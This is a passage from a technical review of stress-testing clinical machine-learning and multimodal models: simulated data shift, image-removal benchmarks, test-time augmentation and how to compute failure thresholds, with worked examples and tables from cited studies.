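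The scenarios do not isolate the types of shift as cleanly as their names suggest. In the second, sepsis also became more common, and the risk associated with the same inputs may have changed. The retrained models had more data as well as newer data, so some of their advantage may come from the larger amount. The change of definition by itself seems to have had little effect on performance. On the last batch, the baseline scored 0.852 when trained on the old definition and 0.853 when trained on the new one.

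### Changing one thing at a time

A tester can isolate a cause by altering the records directly while keeping the patients and the model fixed. D'Amour and colleagues, for example, changed the recorded time of day and removed blood tests.

**Missing values** need the most care, because it matters which values disappear. *The application of unsupervised deep learning in predictive models* describes a simulation that deletes 90% of normal values and 5% of abnormal ones, to imitate how laboratory results appear in real records. If 80 of 100 results are normal, 8 normal and 19 abnormal results remain, so about 70% of the recorded values are abnormal. Deleting 73 results at random would leave that share at about 20%. Both methods delete the same number of results, but a model that treats a missing test as a sign of health would respond to them very differently.

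**Measurement units** are easier to test. A creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL equals about 88 µmol/L, so the tester can convert the values for some patients without changing the label, and make the test more severe by converting them for a larger share of patients.

**Test frequency** affects any input that summarises several readings. If a model uses the highest heart rate of the day, deleting every second reading can lower that input but cannot raise it, even though the patient's health has not changed.

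A tester can change **the outcome rate** without altering any patient's record. *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation* describes a method, tried on non-medical data, that repeatedly removes 30 random positive cases and adds 30 random negative ones. The sample size stays the same while prevalence falls, from 45% to 8% in that paper. If the added cases are copies, the tester must keep all copies of a patient in the same set, either training or test.

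**The link between predictor and outcome** is the hardest to change, because a real record shows only what happened to that patient. Testers can redefine the outcome, or generate outcomes from a formula and then change one of its terms. *Imputation Free Deep Survival Prediction with Conditional Variational Autoencoders* uses simulated patients partly because nobody can establish exactly why values are missing from real records.

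After testing each change separately, the tester should combine them, because their effects may not simply add up. A model might perform almost as well without creatinine if it can use urea, another measure of kidney function, and vice versa, but it would perform much worse without both.

### Patients who could not exist

Another kind of test changes one clinical value and checks whether the predicted risk moves in the expected direction. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (2026) lists 12 such changes for intensive care. For example, the risk of deterioration should rise if oxygen saturation falls by five points or mean arterial pressure drops below 65 mmHg.

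Blood pressure shows the difficulty. Mean arterial pressure is roughly

(systolic pressure + 2 × diastolic pressure) / 3

A patient with a blood pressure of 140/80 has a mean arterial pressure of 100. If the tester changes only the mean to 60, the record describes an impossible patient, and the tester may learn little from a strange prediction about how the model behaves on real patients. Changing the blood pressure to 84/48 as well makes the record consistent. But a real patient with that pressure would probably also have a faster heart rate and perhaps a higher lactate, so a consistent record can still be very unlikely. Comparing the altered record with the most similar real ones helps detect this.

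The expected direction can be wrong too. One rule in the list requires a prediction of death to stay the same when the type of intensive care unit changes. If the type of unit reflects something about the illness that the other inputs omit, a well-calibrated model's prediction may rightly change with it. All 12 rules had support from guidelines or expert consensus, but they had not yet been checked by clinicians or against patient data.

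Unrealistic records don't easily explain some failures. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues tested models that predict death in hospital. Axios' *AI failed to detect critical health conditions* (2025) reports that some models trained only on patient data failed to recognise about 66% of potentially fatal injuries. TechTarget reports that models gave no alert for very slow breathing or low blood sugar, and that they overestimated the risk of moderate injuries and underestimated the risk of severe ones.

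*DeVisE* (2025) applies the same kind of test to text. It changes a vital sign in an intensive care patient's description between five levels, from very low to very high, and checks whether language models respond.

### Medical image questions without the image

Multimodal models accept images as well as text, and developers often test them with multiple-choice questions. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) altered such questions from two medical benchmarks, NEJM and JAMA, named after the journals. They tested six models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of them, leaving out DeepSeek-VL2, which did poorly throughout. Guessing would score 20% on the 175 questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the image.

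| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **743 NEJM questions** | 80.9 | 80.0 | 80.9 | 75.9 | 66.9 |
| Image removed | 67.6 | 65.0 | 67.0 | 66.5 | 37.3 |
| **175 questions that need the image** | 66.3 | 67.4 | 61.7 | 58.9 | 46.3 |
| Answers reordered | 70.9 | 70.3 | 64.0 | 55.4 | 46.9 |
| All wrong answers replaced | 90.9 | 92.6 | 89.1 | 85.1 | 84.0 |
| Image removed | 37.7 | 37.1 | 37.7 | 33.7 | 3.4 |
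| Image removed, answers reordered | 32.0 | 33.1 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 0.6 |
| Image removed, all wrong answers replaced | 20.0 | 17.1 | 20.0 | 17.1 | 2.3 |
| **40 questions tied to a visual feature** | 83.3 | 80.8 | 76.7 | 71.7 | 36.7 |
| Image swapped to fit another answer | 51.7 | 47.5 | 52.5 | 37.5 | 41.7 |

Without the image, most models scored above chance, but their accuracy fell to about chance when the team replaced the wrong answers with ones from unrelated questions. This suggests the original options contained a clue, which the models either worked out or remembered from training. GPT-4o scored below chance because it often refused to answer, which is arguably the best response when the image is missing.

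The evidence that order matters is weak. After reordering, GPT-5 answered 10 fewer of the 175 questions correctly without images, but eight more with images. Gu and colleagues treat the loss as evidence of a shortcut and the gain as possibly random, but the two changes are so similar in size that both could be due to chance.

They also interpret the drop after the image swap as a sign that models rely on learned pairings of images and answers. However, GPT-5 still got 51.7% right, so it must often have used the new image. A model that ignored the new image and kept its original answer would be wrong nearly every time. The team acknowledges that the replacement images may have been harder to interpret.

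*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the image-removal test on newer models. Without the images, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks. In a separate test, current models were given no image but confidently described one more than 60% of the time. When the team asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose non-existent scans and photographs, its answers often included urgent conditions such as heart attack and melanoma.

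The benchmarks are much of the problem. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, and it outscored the leading multimodal models and radiologists on held-out questions.

### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

A model that scores well without images may still use an image when it has one. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* by keeping each yes-or-no question fixed and substituting another patient's X-ray. A correct answer should stay the same if the new patient has the same finding status and change if the status is the opposite.

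| | Accuracy, original X-rays | Correct answers changed, same status | Correct answers changed, opposite status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (sees no image) | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |

The first three models used the image, but about half of their correct answers stayed the same when they should have changed. Mistral's answers changed about equally often in both cases, so they did not depend on the finding. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. On questions where the finding was always present, the text-only model scored 91.8%, higher than any of the three models that used the image.

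Labels taken from radiology reports contain errors, so even a perfect reader might not score 0% and 100% in the last two columns. But two radiologists who read a balanced set of 200 cases scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%. All the systems were open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the results may not apply to the strongest commercial models.

### Which changes could happen in care?

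Sensitivity to the order of answer options is more relevant to exams than to clinical shift, because patients don't come with a list of five possible answers. A missing image is a more realistic test, because an upload can fail, and a model that then describes a scan it never received is dangerous. Format can still matter if the hospital's software controls it. For example, an update that changes the order of laboratory results in a prompt would be an acquisition shift, and the right test would run the model on both the old and new prompts.

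Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, tested changes closer to what patients say. Clinicians wrote cases in a plain version and a harder one with irrelevant details, everyday language, contradictions, emotional language, a jumbled timeline or a different patient background. Each of the six changes had only 40 cases. The team ran seven models in December 2025 and January 2026, and another language model scored the answers.

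Everyday language barely affected the four largest models, each of which went from 39 correct judgments of urgency to 38. Contradictions between a patient's account and the clinical findings had more effect, for example when a patient denied alcohol use but blood tests suggested otherwise.

| | Correct, plain version | Correct, harder version | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
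| GPT-5 | 33 of 40 | 29 of 40 | 9 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39 | 35 | 4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 34 | 38 | 2 | 6 |
| Qwen3-Max | 40 | 34 | 6 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33 | 26 | 9 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B, further trained on medical text | 28 | 20 | 14 | 6 |

Shen and colleagues emphasise the share of correct answers that became wrong, which was 27% for GPT-5 (9 of 33) and 6% for DeepSeek (2 of 34). This measure does not count wrong answers that became correct. Overall, DeepSeek did better on the harder cases, and Qwen3-Max lost more correct answers than GPT-5.

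Some of the paired cases differ in more ways than intended. In the printed example for patient background, a 45-year-old male engineer has crushing chest pain, while a 68-year-old female cleaner mainly complains of itchy feet and mentions chest tightness in passing. A model's responses could differ because of the complaints rather than the patients' sex, age or job.

The study's main measure of how well models extract information is also hard to interpret. It multiplies two shares, each at most 1, and divides the product by the logarithm of one more than the answer's length. No answer could score above about 3.3, yet the reported averages reach 6.5. Shen and colleagues consider 240 cases too few for regulatory assurance, and all the cases came from clinicians at one institution.

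Newer versions have replaced most of the commercial models in these studies, so the published scores don't show how current products perform. No one seems to have published a rerun of Gu and colleagues' full set of tests on the leading models of late 2026. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven recent systems on 32 real cases and found that models stopped reading an image after the first finding and gave wrong answers without expressing doubt. Because the team didn't alter the cases, the results can't show which features caused the errors. One of the researchers is from FutrBridge, a company that invites AI developers to have their models tested on the study's 28 unpublished cases.

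## Test-time augmentation as a probe and as a remedy

The stress tests described so far alter inputs to measure how a model's performance changes across a group of patients. Test-time augmentation makes similar alterations to one patient's input while the model is in use. Software makes several altered copies of the input, runs the unchanged model on each, and combines or compares the outputs.

For a classifier, the procedure has three steps:

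1. Choose K transformations that should leave the diagnosis unchanged. One of them is usually "no change", so that the set includes the original.
2. Run the model on each transformed copy. This gives K scores, p₁ to p_K.
3. Average the scores to get the prediction, and measure their spread to get an estimate of uncertainty.

mean: p̄ = (p₁ + … + p_K) / K

variance: s² = [(p₁ − p̄)² + … + (p_K − p̄)²] / K

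A segmentation model, which outlines a structure by scoring every pixel, needs one more step. If the software turns the image by 90 degrees, the outline comes out turned as well, so the software has to turn it back before averaging. For a transformation t with inverse t⁻¹, the result for one copy of image x is

p = t⁻¹(model(t(x)))

The software then calculates the mean and variance for each pixel. This is why MONAI, a free software library for medical imaging, requires the random transformations to be invertible. Flips and quarter turns only move pixels, so the software can undo them exactly. A 15-degree turn requires estimating values between pixels, which blurs the image slightly.

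### Two patients with the same average

In this made-up example, a hospital flags patients who score above 0.5.

| | Original | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Copy 5 | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| Patient B | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.083 | 0.29 |

Patient A's score is above the threshold on every copy. Patient B's is above it on three of five, and the model would not have flagged this patient from the original alone.

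A hospital can use the mean of these numbers to improve the prediction, which helps if the errors on different copies partly cancel. It can also use their spread to flag uncertain cases, and so send patient B to a doctor whatever the mean is.

The third use is to probe a closed commercial model that returns only a score. Highton and colleagues designed their simulated CT damage for testing closed models, though they tried it on their own networks. The tester keeps the results for each transformation separate. Suppose copies 2 and 4 are the brightened ones. If brightening also raises the score in many other patients, the product is sensitive to brightness. When a product returns only "yes" or "no", the tester can count how often the answer changes. The probe tests the whole product, including any step that normalises brightness before the model runs.

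The variance measures how strongly the score depends on the chosen transformations, not the probability that the prediction is wrong. Suppose a third patient has cancer, and the model gives scores between 0.02 and 0.04 on all five copies. The variance is tiny, but all five predictions are wrong, perhaps because the training data contained no tumours of that kind. All the copies pass through the same weights, so whatever the model failed to learn affects every score.

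Augmented copies of an image also share the effects of most acquisition shifts. After the Scottish software upgrade, flipping or rotating a mammogram would not have removed the effects of the new image processing, so the scores for all the copies would probably have been too high.

### How the method developed

Averaging predictions over altered copies of an image began as a minor detail of image-recognition systems. In 2012, Krizhevsky and colleagues cut five patches from each photograph, added their mirror images, and averaged the ten predictions.

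Ayhan and Berens (2018) used the spread as a measure of diagnostic uncertainty. Their method, described in *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification* (Kurz, Hauser and colleagues, 2022), was to make 128 altered copies of each retinal photograph and take the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the scores. When they referred the most uncertain cases to a doctor, the AUC on the remaining cases rose. This shows that the spread identifies hard cases, but the benefit to patients depends on how well doctors read those cases.

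In a 2020 follow-up, the median score over 128 augmented copies was better calibrated than the alternatives tested. The method did as well as an ensemble of three separately trained networks at choosing which cases to refer. Kurz and colleagues reviewed 22 studies, only four of which used test-time augmentation, and described the settings of all 22 as very artificial.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Aleatoric uncertainty estimation with test-time augmentation for medical image segmentation*, gave the method a mathematical basis. They treat a scan as one of many that the machine could have produced from the same anatomy:

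X = T(X₀) + e

X₀ is the underlying image, T is a change of position, angle or size, and e is random noise. Since nobody knows which T and e produced a given scan, the software draws many plausible values, reverses each one, and runs the model on the result. The draws should match real variation. For example, a fetus can lie at any angle, so the software draws rotations from the full circle for fetal brain scans.

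They measured uncertainty with entropy, which for a set of predicted labels is

H = −Σ q ln q

where q is the share of copies that received each label. Patient A's entropy is 0 because all five copies received the same label. Patient B's is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.67, close to the two-label maximum of 0.69. For a whole organ or tumour, the team divided the standard deviation of its estimated volume by the mean volume.

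Test-time augmentation with 20 copies of each image raised a standard network's average Dice score on fetal brains from 91.9% to 92.9%. With 40 copies, a 3D version's score on brain tumours rose from 88.4% to 89.4%. More copies brought no further gain. The method also produced fewer confident errors than dropout, which repeats the prediction with random parts of the network switched off.

Test-time augmentation can raise average accuracy slightly while introducing many new errors. In *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020) averaged networks' predictions over 30 flipped, cropped and enlarged copies of each everyday photograph. One network's accuracy rose from 69.4% to 71.0%, but just over a third of the labels that averaging changed ended up wrong. Cropping helped the networks recognise roses by their petal texture, but made bougainvillea harder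 to recognise because its telltale white stamen was often outside the crop. A crop could also remove a small lesion from a scan.

To fix this, they learned a weight for each transformation from labelled images. On one flower dataset, this raised a network's accuracy from 90.3% to 92.6%, while plain averaging reached 90.5%. On the larger ImageNet dataset, learned weights did no better than plain averaging for most networks.

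### When averaging lowers accuracy

Test-time augmentation can also make a medical classifier worse overall. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (Medeiros, 2026) tested four models on three public image collections. Each prediction was the average over 50 altered copies of an image, excluding the original. The alterations were flips, crops, rotations of up to 15 degrees, blur, and changes in brightness and contrast. The table shows accuracy with and without augmentation.

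| | Logistic regression | Two-layer network | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel tissue | 51.3% → 46.0% | 50.4% → 49.9% | 88.1% → 59.6% | 87.0% → 55.4% |
| Skin lesions | 67.3% → 66.9% | 68.4% → 68.4% | 75.7% → 73.2% | 74.2% → 75.8% |
| Blood cells | 74.7% → 67.1% | 79.5% → 70.7% | 94.5% → 79.8% | 95.7% → 85.7% |

Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 combinations, although three of the falls were about half a point or less. In the detailed results for the convolutional networks, the damage did not grow with the number of copies, contrary to what Medeiros writes in the abstract. ResNet-18 lost up to 43 points on bowel tissue with a single altered copy, and 31.6 points with 50. Averaging removes errors that vary randomly between copies, so the remaining loss must come from errors that most copies share.

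Medeiros attributes these mainly to batch normalisation, a step in both convolutional networks that subtracts a stored mean from each internal signal and divides the result by a stored standard deviation. Both values were calculated during training, which used only unaltered images, so they did not fit the altered copies. For example, if the stored mean is 10 and the stored standard deviation is 2, a typical signal of 10 becomes 0. If the alterations lower the typical signal to 8, the next layer receives −1 instead.

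The evidence for this explanation is mixed. With ten copies, ResNet-18 lost 9.2 points on blood cells. Adding the original image cut the loss to 7.2 points, and also recalculating the stored values from altered images cut it to 1.3. But recalculation made the results worse on bowel tissue, and the two simplest models lost 7.7 and 8.8 points on blood cells even though they don't use batch normalisation.

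Low resolution probably contributed, because the images measured only 28 by 28 pixels and rotating such a small picture by 15 degrees changes a large share of its pixel values. Wang and colleagues worked with much larger images, and test-time augmentation improved their networks even when trained without altered images, so unfamiliar transformations don't always do harm. But their task was segmentation, and no one has repeated Medeiros's experiment at clinical resolution with the same networks. Medeiros's result is a good reason to check the method on each model before using it, but weak evidence that it would harm a typical hospital system.

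### Calibrating a closed model

Averaging predictions can improve the predicted risks even when it doesn't improve the ranking of patients. Le, Paschali and colleagues tested this on CT scans, with one set of models for blood clots in the lungs and another for bleeding in the skull. They made 18 altered copies of each scan by applying six kinds of change (scaling, rotation, shearing, motion blur, noise and undersampling) at three severities each.

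Their main measure was the expected calibration error, which is lower when predicted risks are closer to observed rates. To compute it, they sorted patients into ten groups by predicted risk, took the gap between the average predicted risk and the observed rate in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighted by group size.

| | Lung clots | Bleeding in the skull |
|---|---|---|
| Original scan only | 0.239 | 0.051 |
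| Plain average of all 19 scores | 0.161 | 0.058 |
| Highest score for each class | 0.336 | 0.229 |
| Learned weight for each copy | 0.159 | 0.043 |
| DualTTA | 0.109 | 0.029 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.242 | 0.032 |
| Ensemble of three networks | 0.224 | 0.031 |

DualTTA, the team's own method, learns a weight for each altered copy and mixes the weighted average with the original score. It limits the mixing so that the diagnosis can't change, unless the average is more confident than the original by over 0.10.

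Better calibration did not make the models better at telling sick patients from healthy ones. For lung clots, the AUC was 0.651 with the original scans and 0.635 with learned weights, so the model remained weak.

A hospital would also need labelled scans to learn the weights. The team used 1,838 for lung clots and 2,174 for bleeding, enough to fit simpler corrections instead. One such correction, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of every prediction by one fitted number. Le, Paschali and colleagues class it as needing access to the model's internals, but for a yes-or-no diagnosis the log-odds can be calculated from the predicted risk. Temperature scaling worked almost as well as DualTTA for bleeding but did not help with lung clots. It can only move risks towards or away from 50%, so it can't correct a model whose risks are all too high. A correction that also shifts the log-odds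 up or down could, but the study did not include one.

The "closed" models were the team's own, but the team used only their outputs. The labelled scans also came from the same sources as the test scans, so the weights might not suit a new scanner. *Test Time Augmentation Meets Post-Hoc Calibration* warns that corrections fitted after training can lose much of their effect when labels are scarce or the data drift.

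### Choosing what a doctor should review

*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) compared ways of choosing which pixels to pass to a human when a network outlines blood vessels in retinal photographs. Test-time augmentation used six versions of each image (the original, two flips and three rotations), and dropout used 30 runs.

Maganti paired each method with three rules. The first sends every pixel above a fixed uncertainty to review, and the second sends the most uncertain quarter of each image. The third multiplies uncertainty u by a factor that is largest when the predicted probability p is near 0.5:

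s = u × (1 − 2|p − 0.5|)

The last column below is calculated from the published error rates.

| Method and rule | Pixels sent to review | Error rate in the rest | Share of all errors sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, fixed limit | 33.4% | 4.8% | 51% |
| Dropout, quarter of each image | 25.0% | 3.8% | 57% |
| Dropout, weighted score | 10.9% | 3.4% | 54% |
| Augmentation, fixed limit | 13.2% | 2.9% | 61% |
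| Augmentation, quarter of each image | 25.0% | 1.3% | 85% |
| Augmentation, weighted score | 12.1% | 2.9% | 60% |

The chance that a wrong pixel had a higher uncertainty than a correct one was 0.881 with test-time augmentation, 0.833 with an ensemble of five networks and 0.722 with dropout. Augmentation was also faster, taking 0.86 seconds per image, compared with 2.65 for dropout and 3.90 for the ensemble.

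The size of its lead over dropout is doubtful. Another table in the same paper lists dropout at 0.838 with the same 30 runs, which would shrink the gap from 0.159 to 0.043. The test set had only 20 photographs, and no clinician took part. Even the weighted rule sends about 32,000 pixels per image to review, too many to check one by one. Maganti also acknowledges that no such rule can catch a thin vessel that the network confidently labels as background.

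Choosing whole patients for review is more practical. Le, Tran and Le (2026) tested this in *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets*, using networks that outline brain tumours. They trained and tested the networks on two public collections, BraTS and UTSW. They counted the worst 20% of outlines in each test as failures and measured how well each uncertainty score identified them.

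| Trained on → tested on | Entropy of one prediction | Test-time augmentation | Three-network ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| BraTS → BraTS | 0.871 | 0.911 | 0.930 |
| BraTS → UTSW | 0.807 | 0.893 | 0.899 |
| UTSW → BraTS | 0.760 | 0.790 | 0.808 |
| UTSW → UTSW | 0.905 | 0.857 | 0.852 |

The values are AUCs. Augmentation clearly outperforms plain entropy only in the second row, the largest test, with 357 patients (95% intervals of 0.86 to 0.92 for augmentation and 0.76 to 0.84 for entropy). This result is encouraging for hospitals that receive a model trained elsewhere. On average, reviewing the 20% of patients with the highest augmentation scores would find 65% of the failures.

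Le, Tran and Le also propose leaving the image unchanged and replacing statistics inside the network with those from training scans. This method's average AUC was 0.873, against 0.863 for augmentation, but it requires access to the network's internals.

### Test-time adaptation changes the model

Unlike test-time augmentation, test-time adaptation updates the model itself, using unlabelled data from the new setting. One common version adjusts the weights to lower the entropy of the predictions, which makes the model more confident about the new images.

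Lowering entropy makes a model more confident, but not necessarily more accurate. A model that labels every patient "healthy" with complete certainty has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value, and repeated updates can push a model towards this collapse. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) tries to prevent it by leaving out images with high entropy, whose updates are large and noisy, and by favouring weights that can change slightly with little effect on the entropy. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) addresses the resulting bias in medical imaging.

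Test-time augmentation with a fixed set of transformations gives a patient the same result regardless of which patients came before. Continuous adaptation changes the model's weights as it processes images, so a patient's result can depend on earlier patients. Adaptation also can't be done from outside a closed product. Medeiros's recalculation of the batch-normalisation values is a mild form of adaptation because it changes numbers stored inside the network.

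### Which transformations are safe

As in an image stress test, the transformations must keep the correct label the same, and a correct outline must move with the image.

A left-right flip breaks this rule when the correct answer depends on side. If a model reports whether a stroke is in the left or right half of the brain, flipping the scan reverses the correct answer. For a stroke on the left, a perfect model would give "left" a probability of 1 on the original and 0 on the flipped copy, and the average would be a meaningless 0.5. The flip becomes usable if the software swaps the flipped copy's "left" and "right" scores before averaging, just as it flips an outline back.

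The table applies the rule to other tasks.

| Task | Usually keeps the correct answer | Can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying a patch of tissue or a blood cell | Flips, quarter turns | Strong colour changes, if stain colour matters |
| Reading a chest X-ray | Small rotations, slight brightness changes | Left-right flip, because the heart's position matters |
| Finding small lesions | Small shifts and rotations | Crops or blur that remove the lesion |
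| Measuring a lung nodule | Shifts, flips | Enlargement, unless the software corrects the measurement |
| Judging tissue density on CT | Shifts, small rotations | Brightness or contrast changes, because pixel values represent density |

Enlarging a scan by 10% in every direction increases a nodule's apparent volume by 33%, which could make a stable nodule look like it is growing. Augmentations of signals also need to preserve the correct label. *Quantifying deep neural network uncertainty for atrial fibrillation detection with limited labels* hides a random 10% of each heart tracing. This is reasonable for atrial fibrillation because the irregular rhythm usually runs through the whole recording, but in a different task it could hide the only abnormal beat.

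A transformation can satisfy the rule and still be unsuitable for a particular model. Turning or mirroring a patch of bowel tissue doesn't change what the tissue is, yet Medeiros's networks did much worse on altered patches. Before averaging predictions, a hospital should therefore test the model on labelled local cases and count the diagnoses that become wrong as well as those that become right. It should also include the original image in the average. Doing so reduced the small convolutional network's loss from 37.0 to 8.6 points with only one altered copy.

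When test-time augmentation is used as a probe, a transformation that the model handles badly is worth keeping if it could occur in practice and doesn't change the correct answer. A large change in score then reveals a weakness that averaging would have hidden.

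## How to calculate and report a failure threshold

A failure threshold turns stress-test results into a limit a hospital can act on. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that no model can handle every kind of shift, so an evaluation should establish which kinds a model withstands and how much of each. For noise, blur and other changes with a single severity scale, the tester needs a performance metric, a minimum acceptable value and a curve of that metric against severity. A change in patient mix has no obvious scale, so the tester needs another way to measure its size.

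### Setting the floor and finding the crossing

The clinical use determines the metric. Software that moves urgent scans to the front of a queue mainly needs high sensitivity, because an urgent scan it misses has to wait. If a positive result leads to a biopsy, the software also needs a minimum specificity. The AUC is a poor choice for any product with a fixed decision threshold, since it can stay high while the recall rate jumps, as happened in Scotland.

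The floor can come from current practice or from capacity. If radiologists catch 85% of cases without help, a hospital might refuse anything lower. If a clinic sees 950 healthy patients a week and can follow up 95 false alarms, it needs a specificity of at least 90%. The hospital should set the floor before the test, because someone who has seen the curve could choose a floor just low enough for the model to pass.

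The stress test supplies the metric at each severity. To find the failure threshold, the tester takes the first two neighbouring severities between which the metric falls below the floor and draws a straight line between them. If the metric is m₁ at severity s₁ and m₂ at the next severity s₂, the line crosses the floor F at

failure threshold = s₁ + (s₂ − s₁) × (m₁ − F) / (m₁ − m₂)

The lymph-node results of Bloom and colleagues show how the calculation works, using an illustrative sensitivity floor of 75%. The model trained on full-dose scans found 79.1% of nodes at a quarter of the dose and 70.4% at a tenth. A straight line between those two points crosses the floor at about 18% of the full dose. The model trained on all doses crosses it at about 6%. Plotting sensitivity against noise instead of dose lowers the first estimate to 15% and barely changes the second. The gap between 18% and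 15% is a reason to run one more test in that range.

### When the average passes and a subgroup fails

In this invented example, a hospital uses a model to flag abdominal CT scans with signs of appendicitis so that a radiologist reads them first. The hospital plans to cut the radiation dose by 60%, which raises noise by about 58% under the square-root rule. It requires a sensitivity of at least 85%. The test set contains 200 patients with appendicitis, 40 of whom weigh over 120 kg. Larger bodies absorb more X-rays, so these patients' scans are already noisier at the current dose.

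| Added noise | Detected, all 200 patients | Detected, 160 lighter patients | Detected, 40 heavier patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 187 (93.5%) | 150 (93.8%) | 37 (92.5%) |
| 20% | 185 (92.5%) | 149 (93.1%) | 36 (90.0%) |
| 40% | 182 (91.0%) | 147 (91.9%) | 35 (87.5%) |
| 60% | 177 (88.5%) | 145 (90.6%) | 32 (80.0%) |
| 80% | 171 (85.5%) | 143 (89.4%) | 28 (70.0%) |
| 100% | 161 (80.5%) | 138 (86.3%) | 23 (57.5%) |

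For all patients together, the failure threshold is 80 + 20 × (85.5 − 85) / (85.5 − 80.5), or 82% added noise, so the planned dose cut looks safe overall. But for the heavier patients, the threshold is 47%, and at the planned dose the model would detect only about 81% of their cases.

The bootstrap estimates how uncertain those thresholds are. For the heavier group, software draws 40 patients at random from the 40, allowing repeats, and keeps all six versions of each patient's scan together. It then recalculates the curve and the crossing, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the crossings is the 95% confidence interval. The bootstrap has to sample patients, not images or lesions, because results from the same person are not independent. Bloom and colleagues' 4,878 nodes, for example, came from only 61 patients.

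If a patient missed at one noise level is also missed at all higher levels, the interval for the heavier group runs from 0% to about 80% added noise. It starts at zero because in nearly 3% of the resamples, sensitivity is below 85% even on unaltered scans. With 400 heavier patients and the same proportions, the interval would be roughly 35% to 57%. For all 200 patients, it runs from about 54% to beyond the highest level tested. Resamples in which sensitivity never falls below 85% should count as "over 100%", because discarding them would lower the upper limit.

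The hospital therefore has fairly good evidence that noise harms detection more in heavier patients (70% against 89% at 80% added noise), but it knows very little about how much noise is too much for them. A cautious hospital would want the lower end of the interval for sensitivity to stay above the floor. In the heavier group, that interval is about 80% to 97% even on unaltered scans, so the hospital needs to test scans from more of these patients before it can approve any dose cut for them.

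If many small groups are tested, about one in twenty will probably look bad by chance. Naming the groups in advance and reporting their sizes helps readers judge whether a poor result is due to chance. The thresholds also need to be recalculated after any retraining. Islam and colleagues found, for example, that training some networks on altered images had a negative effect for female patients.

### Curves that recover, and changes that combine

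Performance doesn't always fall steadily as severity rises. One of the commercial products in Chen and colleagues' phantom study performed better as the dose fell. Brightness can increase or decrease, so it needs a separate failure threshold for each direction.

Suppose sensitivity is 92%, 88%, 83%, 87% and 81% at severities 0 to 4, and the floor is 85%. The curve falls below the floor at 1.6, rises above it at 2.5 and falls below it again at 3.3. The failure threshold is the first crossing, 1.6. A full report would also give both failing ranges, so that a hospital whose scans are at severity 3 can see that the model passed there.

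The dip might also be noise. With 100 sick patients, 83% and 87% differ by four people. Testing more severity levels on either side of 2, and counting how many bootstrap resamples contain the dip, would help show whether it is real. Fitting a smooth curve that can only fall would remove the dip even if it were real.

A test with too few steps can miss a drop in performance. Rotating images only by quarter turns, for example, would miss the slight blur that other angles add. A composite metric can also hide a drop, as F1 did when Bloom and colleagues lowered the dose. Setting separate minimums for sensitivity and specificity avoids this. The failure threshold for the clinical use is then the smallest shift at which either one falls below its minimum.

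Two changes that are harmless on their own can cause a failure together. This table adds motion blur to the invented appendicitis example and shows sensitivity for all 200 patients.

| Added noise | No blur | Mild blur | Strong blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.5% | 91% | 88% |
| 20% | 92.5% | 89% | 84% |
| 40% | 91% | 86% | 78% |

Noise of 40% alone lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points, and strong blur alone lowers it by 5.5. Together they reduce sensitivity to 78%, and the model fails. If the losses simply added up, sensitivity would be 85.5% and the model would pass. The extra loss may occur because the model relies on sharp edges when the texture is noisy and on texture when the edges are blurred. Strong blur lowers the failure threshold for noise from 82% to 15%, so the tester should report a noise limit for each level of blur.

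Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Five kinds of change at six levels each, counting "none" as a level, give 7,776 combinations. Testing the changes in pairs takes 250 runs, plus 26 for the single changes and the unaltered images, but it can miss failures that occur only when three changes are combined. If a hospital knows of an upcoming change, such as a new protocol that alters dose, voltage and slice thickness together, it should test that exact combination.

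### How far the patient mix must move

Patient mix can change in countless ways, so there is no single parameter to vary until the model fails. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (Namkoong, Ma and Glynn, 2022) instead considers all possible mixes and measures stability as the distance from the current mix to the closest one at which the model fails.

The calculation uses these symbols:

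- R is the cost of using the model on a patient. Here it is the model's error rate in that patient's group.
- P is the current distribution of patients, and E_P means the average over P.
- Q is any other mix of the same kinds of patients, and E_Q means the average over Q.
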